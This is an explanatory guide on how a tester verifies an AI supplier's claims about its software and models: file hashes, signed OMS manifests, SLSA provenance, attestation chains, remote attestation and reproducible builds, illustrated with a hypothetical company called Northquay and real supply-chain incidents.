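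Even then, the tester may be running commands on a machine that Northquay controls, and a dishonest operator could make it return the expected hash. Copying the files to the tester's own computer and hashing them there removes much of this risk, although the operator could still hand over the wrong files. Remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a report of what the machine has loaded, is a further check. If the tester can't access the server's files, they can use only the indirect methods for models behind an API.

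### What a match or mismatch proves

A matching hash proves that the bytes are identical but does not show that the model is safe. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes several models shared in 2023 and early 2024 that contained hidden code that could steal data or let attackers run programs on the user's machine. Every download of such a model will still match if the publisher lists its true hash.

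A matching hash does not show where the model came from or whether its description is true. Northquay could download another company's model, rename it quay-chat-8b, hash it and publish the hash. A signature also identifies who vouches for the file. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that customers first decide whether they trust the signer, then check the signature, and trust the signer less if a claim turns out to be false. That last step depends on somebody discovering the false claim, which is a large part of a tester's job.

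A mismatch proves only that the bytes differ, and the tester may have caused it. Some repositories store large files separately and leave a small text file in their place until the user downloads the real one. Hashing that placeholder produces a mismatch even if the supplier is honest, so IBM tells users to download the full weight files of its Granite models before verifying them. The tester may also have used a different algorithm or a different set of files. Sigstore's tool can hash a large file in one-gigabyte pieces, which gives different values from a single hash of the whole file. The tester should rule out these causes before reporting a discrepancy.

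### Models that come in several files

Besides its weight files, a large model usually has a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers the model processes, and a configuration file, which tells the loading program how to assemble and run the model. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that if each file is signed separately, a user could mix signed files that were never meant to go together, such as the weights from one version and the tokenizer from another. The model might then produce nonsense even though every signature is valid.

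The remedy is a manifest, a list of every file with its hash, which the supplier signs as a whole. The supplier can also compute one hash to stand for the entire model, called the root hash. In a simple scheme, each file $i$ has a path $p_i$ and a hash $h_i = H(\text{file}_i)$, and the root hash is

$$R = H(p_1 \| h_1 \| p_2 \| h_2 \| \dots \| p_n \| h_n)$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ means writing one item after another. Everyone has to use the same order and layout, because a different arrangement of the same list gives a different root hash.

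The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) has turned this approach into a common format, OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an OMS signature file as containing the list of files with their hashes and a digital signature over the whole list. The signature file is stored alongside the model, so the supplier can sign the model without altering it. The supplier can sign with an ordinary private key, with a company certificate, or through Sigstore. With Sigstore, the signer logs in with an existing account, Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate, and a public log records the event.

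Verification has two stages. The first is the signature check described earlier for inventories, in which the tool checks the manifest's signature using the key or identity that the tester expects. The second is re-derivation, in which the tool hashes the files on disk and compares each result with the manifest.

### A worked example

Suppose Northquay releases version 3.0 of its model as five files and publishes a signed manifest. The table gives the manifest's values and the results a tester would get from two altered copies. The hashes are invented, and those that don't match the manifest are in bold.

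| File | Published manifest | Copy with one byte changed in the second weight file | Copy with an edited configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 09ad…e1f2 | 09ad…e1f2 | **f46b…3a80** |
| tokenizer.json | c3b8…04d7 | c3b8…04d7 | c3b8…04d7 |
| weights-1 | 5e17…a90b | 5e17…a90b | 5e17…a90b |
| weights-2 | d2c4…7f36 | **1b95…c2e8** | d2c4…7f36 |
| weights-3 | 81f0…2bce | 81f0…2bce | 81f0…2bce |
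| Root hash | 6a9d…f518 | **e803…47bd** | **52fe…9d16** |

In each altered copy, only the altered file's hash and the root hash change. The root hash is a quick test of the whole model, and the individual file hashes show which file was altered.

Northquay's signature on the manifest remains valid in both cases because nobody changed the manifest. Only recomputing the hashes reveals the alteration. The tester also needs the signature check, because if the intruder had written the new hashes into the manifest, the recomputed values would all match but the signature check would fail.

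Red Hat engineers signed a copy of IBM's granite-3.2-2b-instruct and verified it successfully. They then deleted config.json, and the next verification failed with the message "Signature mismatch". The message did not identify the missing file, so a tester has good reason to compare the manifest line by line as well. Sigstore made the error messages more detailed in version 1.1.0.

Suppose Northquay had left config.json out of the manifest. The list then has four lines, and its root hash is 3c72…90ae. Someone edits the configuration as before. The tester hashes the four listed files, and all four match. The root hash matches too, so the test passes, even though the edit could matter a great deal. A configuration file can set how much text the model reads at once, and in some formats it can name extra code for the loader to run.

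This can happen with OMS. Sigstore's tool lets the signer exclude files from the manifest, and by default it excludes those that the version-control system Git uses for its own records. The option is meant for files that do not affect the model's behaviour or that the supplier does not distribute, but the tool cannot check whether an excluded file fits that description. From version 1.1.0, the signature records which files the signer excluded, and the tool can skip them automatically during verification. This is convenient for an ordinary user, but a tester could get a pass without noticing that the configuration was never checked. The same version can also ignore files present in the folder but missing from the manifest.

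Some exclusions are sensible. ralphbean (2025), a contributor to the project, proposed leaving out attestation files by default, so that people can later add signed statements about a model without breaking the original signature. The tester should still read the list of exclusions and compare the manifest with the files that the server opens at start-up. The test report should name any file that the server opens but the manifest omits, because that file is unverified.

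Checking only part of a model can also be legitimate. Some repositories offer the same model in several formats, and a customer uses only one. Because OMS normally hashes each file separately, the tester can check just the files in use, provided the report identifies them.

### Adoption of OMS

A tester in 2026 can't assume that a supplier uses OMS. NVIDIA is the clearest adopter and has signed all the models it publishes in the NGC Catalog since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental and warns that later changes may break compatibility.

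Google's model hub, Kaggle, is harder to classify. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) counts it among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but describes the work as a prototype and an experiment. In that design, the hub signs each model during upload using the uploader's account, so authors have nothing extra to do. This would address a problem that held back an earlier scheme at Hugging Face, which let authors sign their uploads with personal keys. As Chaudhuri and colleagues report, few did, probably because managing the keys was laborious and signing slowed uploads.

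If a producer signs a model only at upload, someone may already have altered it after training. The Coalition for Secure AI therefore advises producers to sign as early as possible and considers a second signature at publication a useful addition.

If a supplier publishes only a hash, the tester can still use the OMS tool to build a manifest of the delivered files. securesign's *Model Transparency*, the documentation for a modified version of the tool, describes a command that computes a model's hash without signing anything. By default, the command leaves out the same files as the signing command. The documentation also covers checking files on a local machine against a signed container image (a packaged copy of software and its files) in a public registry, a case similar to the Northquay server problem.

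### Conversion and quantization

Northquay may serve the model it lists and still fail the test, because it changed the file to suit its servers. Different programs expect weights in different formats. Converting the file can preserve every number exactly but change the order in which the numbers are stored and the labels around them, which changes the file's bytes and therefore its hash.

Quantization goes further and changes the numbers. It stores each weight at lower precision so that the model needs less memory. A model with eight billion weights takes up about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, and about 8 GB at 8 bits. A simple method divides each weight $w$ by a step size $s$ and rounds to the nearest whole number:

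$$q = \operatorname{round}\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad \hat{w} = s \times q$$

The file stores $q$, and the program uses the approximate weight $\hat{w}$ when it runs the model. With a step size of 0.01, the weights 0.734 and 0.731 are both stored as 73, and the program reads both as 0.73. Nobody can recover the original weights from the quantized file, so a tester who has only that file can't reproduce the hash in the inventory.

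A quantized model is a different artifact from the original, though people often call them the same model, which may be fair in conversation. The Coalition for Secure AI asks producers to create a new signature whenever they quantize, fine-tune or otherwise alter a model. By the same reasoning, an inventory should list the quantized file separately, with its own hash and a reference to the original.

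That last statement is also a claim, and the tester can check it by rerunning the conversion. The tester first confirms that the original weights match the inventory, then obtains the exact version of the conversion program and the settings Northquay used. Next, the tester runs the conversion twice on their own machine and compares the results with the file on the server.

| Tester's two results | Server's file | Conclusion |
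|---|---|---|
| Identical | Matches them | The server's file is what the declared conversion produces from the listed original. |
| Identical | Differs | There is a discrepancy. The cause may be another program version or other hardware as well as another model. |
| Different from each other | Differs from both | The conversion is not deterministic, so the hash cannot settle the question. |

The second run matters because some conversion programs are not deterministic, meaning they can give different outputs from the same input. A program may write the current time into the file. Some quantization methods run sample texts through the model to decide how to round, and may choose the samples at random. Graphics processors can add numbers in a varying order, which slightly changes the rounded result.

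If the hashes can't settle the matter, the tester can compare the contents. If only the format changed, every weight should be exactly equal once both files are loaded. If the weights were converted by simple rounding, the tester can read the step sizes from Northquay's file, use them to round the original weights, and compare the resulting whole numbers. This doesn't work for methods that adjust the rounding to the sample texts unless Northquay supplies those texts and the program's random settings. Without them, the tester should report the link between the two files as unverified. Sigstore says its tool could later hash individual blocks of weights instead of whole files. This is meant to make hashing faster, but it might also make comparisons across formats easier.

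### TAIBOM: from dataset to running system

Repeating a conversion links one file to another. In *TAIBOM* (Trusted AI Bill of Materials), Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues propose a way to record links across the whole process, from the training data to the system that answers users.

TAIBOM gives each item a signed record with a version and a hash. For Northquay's model, the first record would give the support-ticket dataset's hash, source and licence. A second would cover the training code and its SBOM. The record of the trained system would refer to both, and a record of the weights would follow. The record of the inference system (the software that runs the finished model) would refer to the weights, the configuration and the inference code. A tester can start with the files on the server and follow the references back to the dataset. If someone has replaced the configuration or retrained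 on a different version of the data without updating the records, a hash in the chain will not match.

Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM with model cards and with the two main SBOM formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, on four tasks, including declaring training data and detecting tampering. They argue that the existing formats can list datasets and hashes but do not bind them to the trained weights. Their comparison covers only features and includes no measured trial, so it does not show how well TAIBOM would work in a company's daily practice.

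The chain also contains statements that no hash can confirm:

| Record | What a tester can recompute | What rests on the signer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The hash, given access to the data | Where the data came from, and that nobody had tampered with it before signing |
| Training code | The hash of the code | That this code, and no other, ran |
| Weights | The hash of the weight files | That training on the listed data with the listed code produced them |
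| Inference system | The hashes of the weights, configuration and inference code | That the server keeps using them after the test |

The third row is the most important. The hash of the weights depends only on the weights, so the tester can't calculate it from the hashes of the data and the code. If Northquay trained on customer emails and signed a record naming the support tickets, all the hashes would still match. To test whether the weights came from the recorded data and code, someone has to observe the training and sign a build record, or repeat the training.

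Safronov and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that "trusted" does not mean "secure" in their framework, which assumes that dataset providers and signers are trustworthy. This limits their claim that TAIBOM helps to detect data poisoning, the planting of harmful examples in training data. TAIBOM can reveal examples that someone added after the provider signed the dataset, but a dataset poisoned before signing still has a valid hash. They also leave open how to withdraw signed records after someone discovers that a component was compromised.

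For datasets of petabytes (millions of gigabytes), Safronov and colleagues suggest signing hashes of a sample of blocks instead of the whole dataset. If the sample is a random fraction $f$ of the blocks and someone later alters $k$ blocks in the dataset, the chance that the check misses all of them is roughly $(1-f)^k$. With a 1% sample, the check misses a change to 100 blocks about 37% of the time and a change to a single block 99% of the time. Anyone who knows which blocks are in the sample can alter the others without the check detecting it.

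## How does a tester check an attestation chain?

Attestations record who made Northquay's files and what went into them, which a hash cannot show. If each attestation lists the previous step's outputs among its inputs, the attestations form a chain that a tester can follow from the source code to the running chatbot.

A program can check a signature in a moment. Most of the tester's work is deciding whether each signer had the authority to sign, and whether the records connect to one another and to the files that customers use.

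### The in-toto statement

An in-toto attestation has three layers, which Xygeni's *Attestation format*, a security vendor's documentation page, lists as the envelope, the statement and the predicate. The statement is the middle layer, and in-toto's *Statement layer specification* gives it three main fields:

- The subject lists the artifacts that the attestation is about, each with a name and a hash.
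- The predicate type is a web address that identifies the kind of claim, such as a build record or an SBOM.
- The predicate holds the claim itself.

The envelope contains the statement and a signature over the statement's exact bytes. The subject includes a hash as well as a name, so a tester can detect when someone has attached the attestation to a different file, even if that file has been renamed to match.

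### SLSA provenance and its levels

A common format for build records comes from SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), a set of security guidelines established by industry consensus. SLSA uses the word "provenance" for verifiable information about where, when and how someone produced an artifact. Suppose a build service compiles the program that runs Northquay's chatbot. Its provenance might contain the following:

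| Field | Northquay's build record |
|---|---|
| Subject | quay-server, hash 90c7…2b1e |
| Predicate type | SLSA provenance, version 1 |
| Build type | The build service's standard template for compiling a program |
| External parameters | Northquay's code repository; release 3.0 |
| Resolved dependencies | Source commit a41f…77d0; fastserve 0.9.2 |
| Builder | The build service's identifier |

A commit is a saved state of the source code with its own hash. External parameters are the settings that a user of the build service can change, so the tester has to check them. At SLSA's highest level, the record must list all of these parameters, but its list of dependencies need only be a "best effort". A record that conforms to the format could leave out crashnote, so the tester can't treat a library's absence as evidence that the build did not use it.

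The build levels describe how hard it would be to falsify the record. SLSA's *Security levels* starts at 0, which has no requirements.

| Build level | What the producer needs | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A record of how the build ran | Anyone who controls the build can write a false record. |
| 2 | A hosted platform that generates and signs the record | Code running in one build may affect another build or reach the signing credentials. |
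| 3 | A platform that also isolates builds and keeps signing credentials out of their reach | The platform itself may be compromised, or the source code may be malicious. |

A SLSA level applies only to the artifact whose build the record describes, not to that artifact's dependencies, so a Level 3 program can include a library that has no provenance.

### Transparency logs

Rekor is Sigstore's public log of signatures. It is append-only, so its operator can add entries but cannot change or delete old ones without leaving evidence. Sigstore's certificates expire within minutes, so a tester who checks a signature six months later needs evidence that the signer made it while the certificate was valid. A dated log entry or a separate signed timestamp can provide that evidence. Because the log is public, Northquay can also monitor it for signatures in its name that it did not make.

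The tester doesn't have to download the whole log to confirm that it contains an entry. The log combines the hashes of its entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains. With four entries, whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_4$, and leaving out some formatting details, the root is

$$R = H\big(H(h_1 \| h_2) \,\|\, H(h_3 \| h_4)\big)$$

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies $h_4$ and $H(h_1 \| h_2)$. The tester computes $h_3$ from the attestation, combines it with those two values and compares the result with the root hash, which the operator has signed. The number of supplied values grows slowly with the size of the log, and a proof for a log with a billion entries needs about 30 values.

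A supplier can send this proof with the attestation so the tester can check it offline. An online search is still worthwhile if the log allows searches by hash, because it may reveal another attestation for the same file that the supplier did not mention.

### Following one chain

At each link in the chain, the tester does five things:

1. Verify the signature on the record.
2. Confirm that the signer is one the tester accepts for this step.
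3. Compare the hash in the subject with the tester's own hash of the artifact.
4. Compare the inputs with the outputs of earlier steps.
5. Confirm that the log contains the entry.

Suppose Northquay publishes these records for version 3.0 of its chatbot. A base image is a ready-made starting point for a container image.

| Step | Signer | Main inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Code-hosting service | A reviewed change | Commit a41f…77d0 |
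| Build | Build service | Commit a41f…77d0; fastserve 0.9.2 | Server program 90c7…2b1e |
| Image | Build service | Server program **f3d8…61ac**; base image 5c02…e8b4 | Container image 2e5b…0f93 |
| Model | Training platform | Dataset 41b7…e90c; starting model d1a6…358c | Model 3.0, root hash 6a9d…f518 |
| Deployment | Release system | Image 2e5b…0f93; model 6a9d…f518 | Deployment settings 74ce…b21a |

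All five signatures verify, the signers are as expected and the log contains every entry. The tester's own hashes of the commit, the program, the image, the model and the deployment settings match the subjects. But the image contains a server program, with the hash f3d8…61ac, that no earlier step produced. The build record accurately describes a program that Northquay compiled but did not ship.

There may be an innocent explanation. The build service may have compiled the program a second time while making the image, and a new timestamp inside the file would change its hash. An engineer may have added an urgent fix by hand, or an intruder may have swapped the program. In all these cases, the source record doesn't support any conclusion about the software in the image. The tester should extract the program from the image, hash it to confirm which one is there, and report the gap.

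Four inputs in the table also match no earlier output, which is normal because Northquay obtained fastserve, the base image and the starting model from other organisations, and its dataset from its own support records. For these inputs, the tester looks for an attestation from whoever produced them, or at least a hash from another source. The record should include hashes here because a publisher can move a version label to a newer image. An example in Docker's documentation lists a base image by both its version label and its SHA-256 hash, and only the hash identifies the image that the build used.

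A tester can rarely trace every outside input back to its origin. SLSA's *Build*, the part of the specification on verification, makes this tracing optional and notes that some input far enough back, such as the compiler that compiled the compiler, will have no provenance. The test report should state where the tester stopped.

Container images complicate the comparison of subject hashes. An image that supports two kinds of processor has a hash for each version and another for the index that lists them. An SBOM may describe only one version, so a tester who searches for it under the index's hash will find nothing and may wrongly report the SBOM as missing.

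### Deciding which signers to accept

The tester needs a list of acceptable signers before opening the records. SLSA recommends listing each signer with the build platform it may sign for and the highest level at which the tester trusts that platform. For instance, GitHub can sign for builds on its own service but not for builds on Google's. In SLSA's example, one builder labels itself Level 3, but the verifier trusts it only to Level 2.

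The tester also has to know which repository and settings to expect. The producer may publish these expectations, which is convenient but lets the producer define what counts as a pass. Alternatively, the tester can accept the first version and investigate any later change, which works only if the first version was sound. A tester could combine the two approaches by writing down what Northquay's older releases and public documentation imply, then asking Northquay to explain any difference.

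NVIDIA's *Supply Chain Verification*, a guide for users of its AICR software for AI computing clusters, shows how precise the rule for accepting signers has to be. AICR's container images are signed on GitHub by a workflow, an automated script. The signing certificate names the workflow, but any other repository can call the same workflow, and the resulting certificate will name that workflow too. A rule that checks only the workflow's name would therefore accept an attestation that a stranger obtained this way, so the guide tells users to require the AICR repository as well. Some commands in an earlier version of the guide accepted a signature from any workflow in the repository.

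NVIDIA tested its rule on cases that ought to fail. With Kyverno, a program that checks software before a Kubernetes cluster runs it, the rule admitted a current release and rejected an older one that a different workflow had signed. It also rejected the current release when NVIDIA deliberately set the rule to require the wrong repository. Sigstore's Policy Controller, a similar program, admitted the release in that last test, so it cannot enforce the repository requirement. Adding the standard port number to an image's address was enough to get an old release past the Kyverno rule without any check. Testers should try their own checks on inputs that ought to fail, because a check that accepts everything will also report no problems.

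### AICR's stated build level

The earlier version of NVIDIA's guide also had a note about AICR's SLSA level. GitHub's attestation service provides Level 2 by default, and Level 3 requires isolation through a dedicated reusable workflow. AICR was signing from its ordinary release job at the time, so the note said the level claimed elsewhere in the documentation was "being reconciled with the build architecture".

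The current version no longer has this note. It puts the command-line programs at Level 2 and the container images at Level 3, because the separate workflow now signs the images. A customer who only verified signatures during the earlier period could not have told from them that the level was in doubt. The signature identifies the workflow, and the tester has to work out the level by examining how that workflow and its platform operate.

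The guide describes a release workflow that builds the images and then calls the separate workflow to sign them. SLSA's isolation rules apply to the build as well as the signing, so the tester would still want to know whether one AICR build could affect another, for example through shared files.

### When the attestation is valid and the artifact is bad

In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in December 2020, intruders broke into the system that the software company used to build its network-management product. According to SLSA, they installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build. SolarWinds then signed the results with its own certificate and sent them to customers as ordinary updates. The signatures were valid because the company had built and signed those files itself.

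A more recent case involved full provenance records. On 11 May 2026, attackers published malicious versions of TanStack, a family of open-source libraries for web applications, on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers released 84 versions in six minutes. According to GitLab's advisory, each affected package received two versions containing malware that steals passwords and keys. The malware also spread by itself to more than 170 packages, including some under the AI company Mistral's name.

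With LiteLLM, the attackers had stolen a token and uploaded packages themselves. Here they took over the project's own release process. SLSA (2026) describes three stages:

1. The attackers proposed a code change from their own copy of the project. A badly configured workflow ran the proposed code with the project's privileges.
2. That code planted altered files in a cache, a store of downloaded components that the release workflow later reused.
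3. When the release workflow ran, the planted code read the workflow's identity token from memory. The attackers used the token to publish the packages and to obtain valid signatures through Sigstore.

The attestations named the correct repository, workflow and branch. A tester who ran the five checks on one of these packages would have passed it. Comparing the inputs would not have helped, because SLSA's format does not directly record a build's communication with caches and relies on the platform to keep the caches clean.

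Several news reports said that the packages carried valid Level 3 attestations. The SLSA project confirms that the signatures were genuine but disputes the level. npm's built-in provenance reaches Level 2, and a Level 3 platform must prevent one build from planting files in a cache that another build uses. The project has an interest in defending its framework, but anyone can check that the written requirement rules out the cache poisoning used in the attack. The project also concedes that its levels do not cover the faulty configuration that let the attackers in, and that an attacker who fully controls the code inside a trusted builder can still produce conforming provenance.

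Both workflow runs that published malicious packages failed, because the project's own tests caught a problem after the planted code was already running. The attestations did not show these failures, and standard verification tools don't check for them. A tester can look up a run's outcome if the provenance includes an identifier for the run, and a package published by a failed run needs an explanation. SLSA also recommends independent rebuilding, because a rebuilder who does not share the original cache should get a different file from the poisoned one.

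### AIBoMGen and its verification endpoints

SLSA was designed for compiled software, and training a model needs its own record. AIBoMGen, the platform that trains a model itself and signs an AIBOM for the result, produces one. Users can upload data, a starting model and settings, but they can't run their own code. Vandendriessche and colleagues imposed this limit because a user who could run code during training might bypass or falsify the recording. Because of this limit, the prototype handles only classification and regression (sorting items into categories and predicting numbers) in one machine-learning framework, TensorFlow.

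In their tests on one computer with a consumer graphics card, generating the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or 231. That is about 3% of the total time for the shortest jobs and less than 0.2% for the longest. All of these jobs trained the same small model, and a large language model would take longer to hash.

The evidence on security is thinner. The team claims in the paper's abstract that AIBoMGen reliably detects unauthorised changes to all artifacts, but their evaluation reasons through possible attacks and does not report how many alterations they tried or how many the platform caught. They acknowledge that the platform would miss some attacks, including a poisoned dataset in a valid format and an attacker who escapes from the training container or steals the signing key. The prototype signs everything with a single key and does not yet use a public log,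 so outsiders would be unlikely to notice false records signed with a stolen key.

AIBoMGen offers four verification endpoints, addresses to which a tester can send files for checking:

| Endpoint | What the platform does | Can the tester do it without the platform? |
|---|---|---|
| AIBOM and training record | Checks the AIBOM's format and signature and the attestation it refers to | Yes, with the public key and separate tools |
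| Training record alone | Checks the signature and whether the recorded steps follow the rules | Yes, given the rules as well |
| One file | Hashes the file and compares it with the record | Yes, if the tester has the file |
| All stored files | Fetches every file from the platform's storage, hashes them and compares | Only if someone gives the tester copies |

Whether these endpoints are independent depends on whom the tester doubts. The platform has no obvious stake in a particular engineer's model, so its record is better evidence than the engineer's own description. But if the tester doubts the platform, the endpoints are a self-check, because the same organisation made the record, stores the files, runs the checking program and reports the result. A compromised platform could report that everything matches even when it doesn't. The tester should therefore get the public key through a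 separate channel and do the first three checks on another machine. The fourth check can detect accidental damage in storage, but the test report should attribute its result to the platform.

### A gate for incoming models

A tester usually examines one release, while a company may download new models and libraries every day. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that the company put an automatic gate in front of its training and production systems. The gate checks signatures and provenance when they exist, scans the files for harmful code and rejects file formats that can run code while loading. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artifact and records the reasons.

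In their example, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that allows code to run when it loads. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If the company has a sandbox, an isolated environment for running suspicious software, it can load the model there. If the model then unexpectedly tried to contact the internet, the decision would change from quarantine to block.

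This process is useful for independent testing because the receiving company repeats some of the work. A new scan is stronger evidence than the supplier's signed scan report. A package like TanStack's, with perfect provenance, would still go through the scanner and possibly the sandbox, though it is unknown whether they would have caught it.

The paper sets out a position and an evaluation plan but has no results yet. Tan and colleagues intend to test the gate on a reproduced package attack, a collection of malicious models from Hugging Face, and models with hidden backdoors. They define coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would have perfect coverage, so their plan to count false alarms on harmless artifacts is just as important. They accept that the gate may miss subtle backdoors, which change a model's behaviour without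 adding suspicious code.

### Remote attestation

The deployment record in Northquay's chain shows what its release system was supposed to install, but not what the server is running today. Remote attestation addresses this gap with a hardware-signed report of what a machine has loaded.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set out the roles in a 2023 document called RFC 9334. In a test of Northquay's server, they would be filled as follows:

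| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In Northquay's case |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed evidence | The server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware and its keys | The chip manufacturer |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the measurements to expect | Northquay, or the tester |
| Verifier | Compares the evidence with the expected values | The tester |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | A customer |

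A common way to measure software is to fold each component into a running hash. If $c_i$ is the component that loads at step $i$, the measurement becomes

$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(c_i)\big)$$

Changing any component or the loading order changes the final value. The tester sends the server a fresh random number, which the hardware includes in the signed report so that the operator can't replay an old one.

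The final measurement is a string such as 8ed4…5a07, which doesn't reveal the list of components. If Northquay supplies the expected value and the report matches it, the tester learns only that the server runs whatever Northquay measured beforehand. The report becomes independent evidence when the tester can compute the expected value from the software, ideally after rebuilding the software from its source. The tester also has to find out what the measurement covers. Servers often load model weights after start-up, and the report reflects them only if the measured software adds their hash to the report or refuses to load weights with the wrong hash.

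Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, is a large practical example. It handles AI requests too demanding for the user's iPhone or Mac. Apple publishes its servers' software images and records their measurements in a public append-only log. The user's device sends a request only to servers whose hardware reports match a logged measurement. Apple made the hardware, wrote the software and supplies the expected values, so a report alone would mostly be Apple vouching for itself. Publishing the images lets outside researchers derive the measurements and study the software, and the log makes it harder for Apple to run special software for one target without detection. But Apple released source code for only some components, so researchers can't rebuild a complete image from source.

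Similar hardware can record how a model was trained. Vandendriessche and colleagues discuss AICert, which uses measurements from a security chip to tie the training settings and dataset hashes to the finished weights. They left such hardware out of AIBoMGen, citing its cost, dependence on particular manufacturers and a history of attacks that leak protected data.

In 2025, researchers published further attacks, these ones requiring physical access to the machines. In some, the researchers recovered keys that would let an attacker sign false reports. This matters most when the tester doubts the server's operator, because the operator has the machine in its own building. A tester who receives a report from Northquay's server should therefore ask who can open the case, and say in the test report if Northquay can.

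## Can the artifact be rebuilt from its declared source?

According to Northquay's build record, the build service compiled source commit a41f…77d0 into the server program 90c7…2b1e. To test that claim, the tester can compile the same commit on a different machine and hash the result. If the hash is again 90c7…2b1e, the declared source produces that program, and the tester no longer has to trust the build service on this point.

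This works only if the build is reproducible. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. The tester therefore needs the source from Northquay, the exact versions of the compiler and other tools, and the commands that the build service ran. Debian, a free operating system, records each package's build environment in a ".buildinfo" file, which Levsen compares to an SBOM.

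A rebuild on a clean machine could have exposed the SolarWinds implant, because the implant altered the program during the company's own build. But as Levsen points out, software can build reproducibly and still be insecure.

### Why honest builds differ

Two builds of the same source often produce different bytes even when nobody has tampered with either. Levsen's list of common causes emphasizes timestamps and also includes build paths, among others.

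| Cause | What happens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current date into a file. | Set a fixed date, usually that of the last source change. Many tools read it from a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH. |
| File order | The computer lists a folder's files in an order that depends on the disk, and the package stores them in that order. | Sort the names before packing the files. |
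| Build paths | The compiler records the folder it worked in, such as /home/anna/quay. | Build in the same folder, or tell the compiler to replace the path. |
| Time zone and language | A tool formats dates or sorts words by the machine's settings. | Use the same settings for every build. |
| Tool versions | A newer compiler produces different instructions. | Record the versions and install exactly those. |
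| Parallel tasks | Tasks finish in a varying order, and the build stores results as they arrive. | Sort the results before storing them. |

The Reproducible Builds project, which works across many operating systems, keeps a catalogue of the causes of unreproducible builds. Its July report lists new entries for Debian, including a font program whose output varies with the time zone and packages that contain their own log files (Reproducible Builds, 2026).

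The project also maintains tools for testers. Diffoscope unpacks two files layer by layer and shows where they differ. Disorderfs deliberately varies what the file system returns, such as the order of files, so a developer can check whether a build depends on it. Strip-nondeterminism edits a finished build to remove some details that vary from one build to the next.

If Northquay's program and the rebuilt one have different hashes, the tester should find the differing bytes before drawing any conclusion. A single changed date is easy to explain, but the tester should still account for every difference, since Levsen warns that backdoors might be among "all the rest".

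### Debian's rebuilders

Debian runs the largest public test of this kind for which recent figures are available. Its service at reproduce.debian.net takes the packages that users download, recreates each package's build environment from the .buildinfo file, builds the package again and compares the results bit for bit. Levsen gave these results in May 2026:

| Part of Debian | Share reproduced |
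|---|---|
| Forky (the next release), for ordinary PC processors | 97.2% |
| Forky, for RISC-V processors | 91.6% |
| Trixie (the current release), for ordinary PC processors | 95.6% |
| Security updates to trixie, for ordinary PC processors | 82.7% |

The last figure may change quickly because it covers a small set, in which 15 source packages failed. It still matters because an urgent security fix is one of the updates a customer would most want someone to check.

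Even a bit-for-bit comparison can omit some packages. In a mailing-list message about the new rules, Debian (2026) explains that the service does not compare the separate debugging-symbol packages, which help developers trace errors. In some failures, the main package differs only in an identifier, and the real difference is probably visible only in the symbols package.

Debian also has an older test, which builds each package under deliberately varied conditions. Reproducible Builds counted 36,285 of forky's 37,679 source packages, or 96.3%, as reproducible under that test. This result is useful to developers, but it concerns test builds. Rebuilds of published packages are better evidence for a tester who wants to know about the files that users install.

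Debian's release team now blocks a package from entering the next release if it is new and not reproducible, or if it used to be reproducible and no longer is. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

A customer who relies on one rebuilder has only moved their trust from the builder to the rebuilder. Levsen asked his audience to set up more rebuilders, and counted five or six for Debian so far. The June report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a demonstration in which a Debian computer refuses to install a package until two independent rebuilders have signed statements that they reproduced it. The installation also fails if any of the package's dependencies lacks this confirmation.

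A supplier can use a weaker form of the same idea. DevGuard's developers build the security tool's container images on both GitHub and a German government platform, then compare the hashes. An intruder would have to make the same change on both platforms to avoid detection, but the developers still choose the source and the tools.

Rebuilding also becomes harder with time. Nanni, Malka and colleagues, whose 2026 study the July report summarises, tried to rebuild 18,904 Android app versions that F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source apps, had previously confirmed as reproducible. They rebuilt 83%, and 94% of those were still identical, so about 78% of the original set passed again. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failed rebuilds. A tester should therefore rebuild Northquay's program soon after its release and keep copies of all the inputs.

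### OSS Rebuild and looser matches

Most AI software uses Python libraries, for which the results are much worse. Google introduced OSS Rebuild in 2025 to rebuild packages from public registries, including PyPI, without any work by their authors. In *No Snake Oil* (2026), Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied rebuilds of 12,180 popular PyPI releases by OSS Rebuild and by Macaron, a similar tool from Oracle. Reproducible Builds gives their results for wheels, the ready-to-install packages that most Python users download:

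| Tool | Rebuilds identical byte for byte | Source-equivalent rebuilds accepted as equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Macaron | 15.4% | 60.2% |
| OSS Rebuild | 19.1% | 78.9% |

The two columns have different denominators. The second includes only rebuilds whose source code corresponds to that of the published wheel, so it would be wrong to say that looser matching raised OSS Rebuild's success rate from 19.1% to 78.9% of all rebuilds.

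Much of the gap between Debian and PyPI is probably due to record keeping. Debian's rebuilders know which tools the original build used, while OSS Rebuild often has to infer them.

To accept more rebuilds, a tool can normalise both packages, which means reducing harmless variations to a common form before comparing them. If $N$ is the normalisation, the tool accepts a rebuilt package $b$ as equivalent to the published package $a$ when

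$$N(a) = N(b)$$

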